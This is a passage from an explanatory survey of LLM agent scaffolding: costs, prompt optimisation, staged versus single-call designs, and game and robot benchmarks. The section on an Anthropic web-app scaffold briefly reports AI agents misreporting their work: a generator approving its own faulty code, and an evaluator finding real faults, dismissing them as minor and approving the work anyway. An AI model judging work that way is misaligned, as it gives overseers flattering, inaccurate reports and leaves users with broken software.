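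The third saving comes from using cheaper models for some stages. Suppose nine equally expensive stages run on GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Moving four simple stages to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI has priced at $0.10 and $0.50, saves about 44% before caching. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 and $40 for that model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5. Moving the same four stages from Fable to Haiku saves about 39%. The two savings are similar, even though Luna costs one-eightieth as much as Astra and Haiku one-eighth as much as Fable, because the five remaining stages account for most of the cost.

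Anthropic's *Pricing* recommends Haiku for simple tasks. However, its price advantage is smaller for cached text that stages share, which costs $0.10 per million tokens to read with Haiku and $0.20 with Fable 5.2. A cheaper model may also make more mistakes in a summary, and the more expensive stages then build on those mistakes.

### When extra calls are worth the money

A scaffold is sometimes better value than a stronger model. *GVS5H* (2026) compares single calls on coding tasks with a scaffold in which the model manages its own work. The scaffold made every model more accurate and more expensive. With the scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna was as accurate as a single call to the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, at less than half the price.

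A low price per token can be misleading here. Qwen3.8-27B cost only $2.55 per million output tokens, but in its single calls it wrote more than twenty times as much as either OpenAI model, and one pass through the test cost $18.95.

Total token counts can also exaggerate differences in cost. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens with one scaffold as with another (186,600 versus 58,900), but most of the difference was cached text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs differ by a factor of about 1.8.

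Scaffolds can also cost more without being more reliable. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven scaffolds on one software task. The choice of scaffold affected cost more than the way the model received its tools did, and among the more expensive scaffolds, higher cost no longer came with higher reliability.

A revision loop is an obvious place to save tokens. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns customer reviews into business advice. The pipeline used about 30,000 tokens without its evaluation stage and 114,441 with it, because the evaluation can trigger another round of revision. Without that stage, the advice already scored between 92.8 and 94.4 out of 100 in three industries, so the extra 84,000 tokens could have added at most about seven points.

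### The work of writing prompts

Wu and colleagues name the cost of model calls and the manual work of designing the process and writing the prompts as AgentKit's two main limitations. The Crafter agent has 27 published prompts, and changing one can affect every stage that uses the answer to it. SPRING earned a lower reward with GPT-4-turbo, which suggests that switching to a new base model can create more work.

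Automating this work requires a way to tell which stage caused a good or bad result. Suppose a shopping agent buys a suede shoe because its summary stage wrongly called the shoe waterproof. The agent gets a low reward, but the reward doesn't show which stage made the mistake. A training method that penalises every stage equally would teach the action stage not to buy shoes whose summaries match the request. The problem is worse in longer tasks, since a 300-step game with nine stages per step involves 2,700 answers.

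### Rewriting the prompts of a fixed pipeline

The smallest change to a pipeline keeps its stages and dependencies and alters only the wording of the prompts. In DSPy, a programming framework from 2023, the designer defines the stages and a scoring rule, and an optimiser adjusts the prompts. A simple optimiser runs the pipeline on training tasks and adds the stages' inputs and outputs from successful runs to the prompts as worked examples. A later optimiser, MIPROv2, also has a model propose instructions for each stage and tests different combinations of instructions and examples. Both optimisers need a score for the final result, but not a correct answer for every stage.

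Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use written feedback as well as the score. Their optimiser repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

1. It picks one version of the pipeline from a pool and selects one stage to improve, taking the stages in turn.
2. It runs that version on a few training tasks and records the stage's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. A language model reads the stage's current prompt, the records, the scores and any feedback, such as an error message, and writes a new prompt.
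4. The code runs the changed pipeline on the same tasks. If the score rises, the new version joins the pool and goes through a larger test.

In the shopping example, the feedback might be that the shoe was not waterproof. When the model reaches the summary stage, it could compare the summary with the page and add an instruction to report only features that the page mentions.

The optimiser chooses a version to improve from those that score highest on at least one task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. The instructions from a version with a poor average can therefore be carried into later versions if it is good at finding obscure products.

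GEPA relies on a language model to diagnose the failure, and automatic diagnosis is often wrong. Revising the stages in turn limits the damage, because the model only has to improve the current stage and doesn't have to identify which one caused the failure. The rerun also rejects many bad changes, although a harmful prompt can still pass by chance when the test has only a few tasks.

Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO's 24,000. The tasks included mathematics, following instructions and answering questions that need several searches, but no games, household chores or websites. These results show that written feedback can be an efficient signal, but a Crafter game has many more steps that could have caused a failure.

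Better prompts may also cost more to run. GEPA turned a one-sentence prompt for one search stage into a long set of instructions with examples. The added text makes every call more expensive, though caching can reduce the price.

### Searching for a better arrangement

Rewording the prompts can't add a missing dependency, such as the one between `obs` and `action` in AgentKit's WebShop agent, but methods that search over whole designs could.

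Three such methods date from 2024. AgentSquare divides an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, then swaps or rewrites them. ADAS has a language model write new agents as program code, using an archive of earlier attempts for ideas. AFlow also represents designs as code, but uses a tree search to revisit and modify promising versions. Each method proposes a design, tests it on sample tasks and uses the score to guide the next proposal. The score measures the whole design, so the search can find a good combination without showing which stage made it good.

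The tests make this expensive. Trying 30 designs on 20 Crafter games each would take 600 games, or about $3,900 at the $6.51 per game calculated above. Even then, the top-scoring design may have won by luck. If rewards vary between games as much as AgentKit's did, the average over 20 games has a standard error of about 0.5. The best of 30 equally good designs would then appear almost one point better than it is. A designer should therefore test the winner again on new games before adopting it.

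### Training a stage inside the running pipeline

The methods so far do not change the model's weights, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained part of a pipeline while it ran. Their paper, *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, describes AgentFlow, which has four stages, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The planner sets a subgoal and chooses a tool, the executor uses the tool, and the verifier checks whether the agent has enough information. If it doesn't, the result goes into a shared memory and the planner runs again. Otherwise, the generator writes the answer.

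AgentFlow trains only its planner and keeps the other three stages fixed. Plan-and-Act trained its planner on plans based on recorded runs, but AgentFlow's planner learns from the situations its own choices create, including failed tool calls and the verifier's mistakes.

For each training question, the system makes a group of attempts, and a language model marks each final answer right ($R = 1$) or wrong ($R = 0$). Every decision the planner made in attempt $i$ then receives the same value,

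$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, each decision in those two gets about +1.73 and each decision in the other six gets about −0.58. Training makes decisions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the results provide no basis for preferring one decision over another.

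This approach gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, so a pointless search gets as much as the search that found the answer. Pointless searches should also turn up in failed attempts, so their credit tends to cancel out. This takes many attempts, and the approach works only if the agent sometimes succeeds.

Li and colleagues report that AgentFlow's average accuracy was 14.0% higher than that of the best competing systems on agentic tasks and 14.9% higher on search tasks. These differences reflect the tools and the four-stage design as well as the training. Li and colleagues also found that training inside the running system worked far better than supervised training on recorded examples.

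Training all four stages at once would make credit harder to assign, because each stage would be adapting to others that were also changing. Training only the planner avoids this, but the planner then has to learn to work around the weaknesses of the other three stages. If the verifier often stops too early, the planner may learn to find the answer sooner, but training doesn't correct the verifier.

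## Do current reasoning models still need separate stages?

A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, usually doesn't need separate prompts to summarise, plan and check a single decision. When researchers gave a single call and a staged system the same reasoning limit, the single call was usually at least as accurate. Agents built on these models still do better with a record of what they have tried, feedback from the environment and a way to test the result. Most of the controlled experiments use models from 2024 and 2025, so the evidence on newer models comes mainly from developers' accounts of what they removed from their systems.

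### What a single conversation keeps and loses

Instead of using separate stages, a designer can drop the stage prompts and let the model reason freely in a single call. A designer can also keep the prompts but send them one after another in a single conversation, where each answer can draw on everything before it.

| | Separate calls | One conversation with one model | One call with long reasoning |
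|---|---|---|---|
| The code sets the order of the steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| The code can check each answer before the next step | Yes | Yes | No |
| The code can hide earlier text from a later step | Yes | No | No |
| A different model can check the result | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the shopping agent's summary calls a suede shoe waterproof. In a single conversation, the product page is still in the context when the model chooses an action, so the model may notice the contradiction, which it couldn't do in a separate action stage that reads only the summary. But a prompt to check the summary works less well in a single conversation, because the context includes the wrong summary and the reasoning behind it. A separate call can include only the page and the question "Is this shoe waterproof?"

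### Replaying a workflow in one conversation

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running existing multi-prompt designs, both using GPT-4o mini. In the usual version, each role had its own model call. In the other, the code added each role's instructions to the end of a single conversation that kept all the earlier text.

Some of the designs came from AFlow, the automatic search method. Others came from Xu and colleagues' own method, OneFlow, which also searches over designs but favours fewer roles with longer prompts. These are the average scores over three runs:

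| Test | One step-by-step prompt | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 73.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 50.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
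| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 71.2 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The designs beat the single prompt by several points on most tests, and replaying them in one conversation kept most of that gain. AFlow's designs scored lower when replayed on four of the six tests. On HotpotQA, the replayed design lost 3.7 points and fell below the single prompt. Scores there varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The accumulated text may have distracted the model, as it seems to have done when GPT-4 answered SPRING's nine questions in a flat list.

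Merging roles did not lower the scores of OneFlow's designs, but those designs also had less to merge. The two HotpotQA versions have the same score and cost, which suggests that the design had only one role and so nothing to merge.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a single conversation can reproduce a multi-role design exactly. The proof assumes that every role reads the whole history, so it doesn't cover pipelines that deliberately withhold earlier text from some stages. When they ran AFlow's HumanEval design on the open model Qwen-3 8B, the input averaged 3,269 tokens for the single conversation and 2,302 for the separate calls, so the two versions didn't read the same text. The single conversation scored higher, at 90.5% against 86.8%, and took about as long.

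On HotpotQA, AFlow's cost fell from $1.44 to an estimated $0.53. Xu and colleagues calculated the lower figure by counting each token in the final conversation once, as if rereading cached text were free. On MATH, where the model writes more, the saving was only 13%.

A single conversation also matched the separate calls on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with tools. Of the tests in the experiment, this is the most like an agent's work, though still far from a Crafter game with hundreds of steps. The experiment also used GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. It therefore shows that a small model can often follow a staged procedure in one conversation, but not that a stronger model can do without the procedure.

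### The same limit on reasoning

A pipeline may do better than a single call simply because it produces more reasoning. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by giving the single call the same limit on reasoning tokens as their staged system, which followed a sequence of steps set by a planner. They also tested a debate, in which two copies of the model each gave an answer and criticised the other's before a final stage decided.

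The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average percentages of correct answers across the models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single call | Staged system | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
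| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The staged system led only at the 100-token limit, which is too low for useful reasoning. At higher limits it stayed about four points behind, while the debate almost caught up.

The Gemini models often stopped well short of the token limit in a single call. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the staged system as in the single call. The staged system still scored lower, so a shortage of reasoning can't explain the difference.

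Tran and Kiela compared the two systems' answers on the same 1,175 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only with the single call and 72 only with the staged system. For 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the staged system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The staged system considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This sometimes led it to an answer the single call had missed, but more often led it away from the question.

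In these results, stages did not consistently hurt stronger models more. On the harder questions, with a 1,000-token limit, the staged system lowered the DeepSeek-trained model's score by 8.7 points but lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, by only 1.3. With a 5,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% in a single call and 47.0% in a debate. A single call with an added instruction to consider other interpretations of the question scored 45.5%, so most of the debate's advantage may have come from considering more than one interpretation.

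Tran and Kiela also ran several generations of Gemini without a limit on reasoning. Newer models improved both systems, but the single call usually still performed slightly better. None of these tests involved tools or an environment, so no new information arrived between stages. In a game or on a website, a later stage can use the result of the last action, which was not available during the earlier reasoning.

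### Games with the modules switched on and off

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests models on familiar video games with optional modules. The memory module supplies recent moves and written reflections on them. The perception module replaces the picture of the board with a text table that lists where everything is. Three of the six models in the main comparison are reasoning models, listed first here. In 2048 the player merges numbered tiles, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The figures are average scores over three runs:

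| Model | 2048, no module | 2048, memory | Sokoban, no module | Sokoban, memory | Sokoban, text table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 114.2 | 107.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
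| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the game 2048, the memory module raised the scores of the three ordinary models by 37 to 54 points. Random moves score 100.4, so the module mostly stopped these models from playing worse than chance. It slightly lowered the scores of two reasoning models, and o4-mini's gain is uncertain because its score without the module varied by 29 points.

The reflections came from o3, a stronger reasoning model than most of those playing, so the weak models received better advice than they could have written themselves. The module also combines the reflections with a record of recent moves, and that record alone might account for some of the gain.

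In Sokoban, by contrast, the memory barely helped any model, but the text table raised o4-mini's score from 1.3 to 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.0 to 6.0. These two models could apparently plan the moves once they had an accurate description of the board. The ordinary models scored zero even with the table.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested planning and reflection more directly, as stages that run before the action prompt, with agents playing 12 commercial video games. It compared agents with neither stage, reflection only, planning only and both. With GPT-4o, the agent with both stages had the best average rank. In the farming game Stardew Valley, it scored 81.4, compared with 54.9 with planning only, 34.5 with neither stage and 15.6 with reflection only.

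The best version still differed from game to game. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, reflection raised GPT-4o's score from 49.9 to 85.3, but adding planning lowered it to 52.8. In Darkest Dungeon, a role-playing game, no version beat the plain action prompt. Some of these scores are averages of only three trials, so small differences mean little.

Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from the stages, scoring zero in five of the games whichever stages it was given. Park and colleagues suggest that the added text makes the prompt too complicated for a model of this size. SPRING had a similar problem with GPT-3.5-turbo. To benefit from the stages, a model has to be able to write a useful plan and then use it.

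Orak's comparison of stages includes no reasoning model, but its leaderboard shows how much a better base model can matter. In Pokémon Red, agents are scored on how many of 12 story events they reach on the way to beating the first gym leader. GPT-4o reached about 4 events with neither stage and 4.7 with both. In the same two-stage scaffold, GPT-5 reached 10.7, slightly more than the average of three human beginners. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 10 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 9, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, reached none. GPT-5 might have done as well with a single prompt, but Park and colleagues didn't report that version.

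Other results in agent environments are a reason not to drop stages altogether. DeepSeek-R1 did better with ReCAP than with ReAct in both simulated kitchens. GPT-5 did better on long web tasks with WebDART, though WebDART also let it run Python.

### What developers removed

An engineer at Anthropic has described simplifying a scaffold for building web applications as new models came out. The agent receives a request of one to four sentences and works for hours. At first, the scaffold had a planner that expanded the request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator that clicked through each finished feature as a user would.

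| Component | Problem it addressed | What the engineer did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context filled up | Removed them with Opus 4.5 |
| One feature at a time | Models lost track during long builds | Removed it with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator built too little from a short request | Kept it |
| Separate evaluator | The generator approved its own faulty work | Kept it, but moved it to the end of the build |

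A context reset starts a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. The engineer found that Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish, so one agent could work continuously while the software summarised the older part of the conversation. With Opus 4.6, the generator worked for more than two hours without its work being divided into features.

The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by removing many parts at once, but got worse results and couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative.

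The planner avoids technical detail because an early mistake could spread through the whole build. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. But the planner's prompt also told it to be ambitious, whereas the generator received only the short request when run alone. A longer first prompt might therefore have had much of the same effect. Huang and colleagues similarly found that clearer instructions could replace a round of revision.

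The evaluator was an unnecessary expense for parts that Opus 4.6 could already build reliably, but it caught important omissions in harder parts. In a music program, for example, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound. It could find these faults because it used the running program and didn't just reread the code.

The evaluator also needed a good deal of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer compared its judgements with his or her own and revised its prompt over several rounds. The engineer found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

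In one comparison using Opus 4.5, a single agent and the full scaffold each built a program for making simple video games. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much. Its version was playable, while the single agent's games didn't respond to the controls. This is a case report based on a few projects that one person judged, and the large difference in spending makes it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold's structure.

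Newer models also write some of the records that earlier designers had to request in separate prompts. AgentKit's Crafter agent needed several stages to summarise its progress and maintain its list of facts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward as it played the benchmark's unfamiliar games. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. The scaffold still has to save these notes.

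### Language models that control robots

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) offers a more recent test of how much scaffolding the best models need. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model first practises each task in five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

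This scaffold gives the model a memory and lets it decide what to store there. The practice phase resembles Reflexion's repeated attempts, except that the scenes change before the test, so a note such as "the cup is on the left" is useless. A high score would show that a model can succeed with its own notes and code, but not whether a planner or a separate critic would raise the score further.

When a language model controls a robot, the connection between them can matter more than the number of prompts. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move it. This setup separates planning from acting, but the actor is a specialised controller rather than another prompt to the same model.

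Dividing a task poorly can hold a strong model back. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. When the model worked from camera images and controlled the movements directly, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests. When it had to choose from ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the simpler test. The tests come from Toloka, which sells AI data and evaluations, and each episode with direct control cost about $5.

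The best models still depend on feedback and history. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test in which four leading models used the same control software. When the researchers removed feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 33 to 58 minutes.

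Removing the history had a clearer effect. With the full system, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without the history it succeeded in only two. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the failures make sense because a model can't work out that an action has already failed, however much it reasons within a call, if the prompt leaves out the earlier attempts.

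### Reasons to keep separate stages

Cost is one reason to keep some stages, because a good scaffold can let a cheaper model do the work of a more expensive one. In AgentSpec's delivery tests, GPT-5 mini with a better memory earned about as much as GPT-5 with the basic one. The *lmgame-Bench* results suggest another arrangement, where a strong model occasionally writes advice and a cheaper model plays. In tests of such combinations, the gains depend heavily on whether the cheaper model can follow the advice.

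Some tasks require a fixed procedure. A shop's agent may have to confirm a customer's identity before it issues a refund, even if the model would otherwise skip the check. A single condition in the code can enforce this rule by blocking the refund until the check is complete, without a full pipeline. The experiments with single conversations and equal budgets don't test whether the model carries out every required step, because they score only the final answer.

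A pipeline also leaves a record of each stage's answer, but an agent can keep a detailed record without stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that writes every event to a permanent log outside the model's context. If the software crashes, a new copy can read the log and continue. This log shows what the agent did, while a pipeline can also require a written reason or a list of evidence at a particular point. It is unclear which record makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

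The evidence is better for running a check in a separate call. Anthropic's account of its evaluator is only a case report, but the experiments on unhelpful conversation history tested the idea directly. Accuracy was higher when a separate first stage was not shown the assistant's earlier mistakes than when one prompt did the whole analysis. Using a different model for the check might also help, because it may not make the same false assumptions, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

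Long tasks can still exceed a model's context. The Anthropic engineer who removed the context resets relied on "compaction", in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. This is still a summary stage, although the designer no longer has to write it for each application, and it can lose information as AgentKit's summaries can. Anthropic's permanent log partly remedies that loss because the agent can go back and read the original events, but the agent must first recognise that its summary has left something out.
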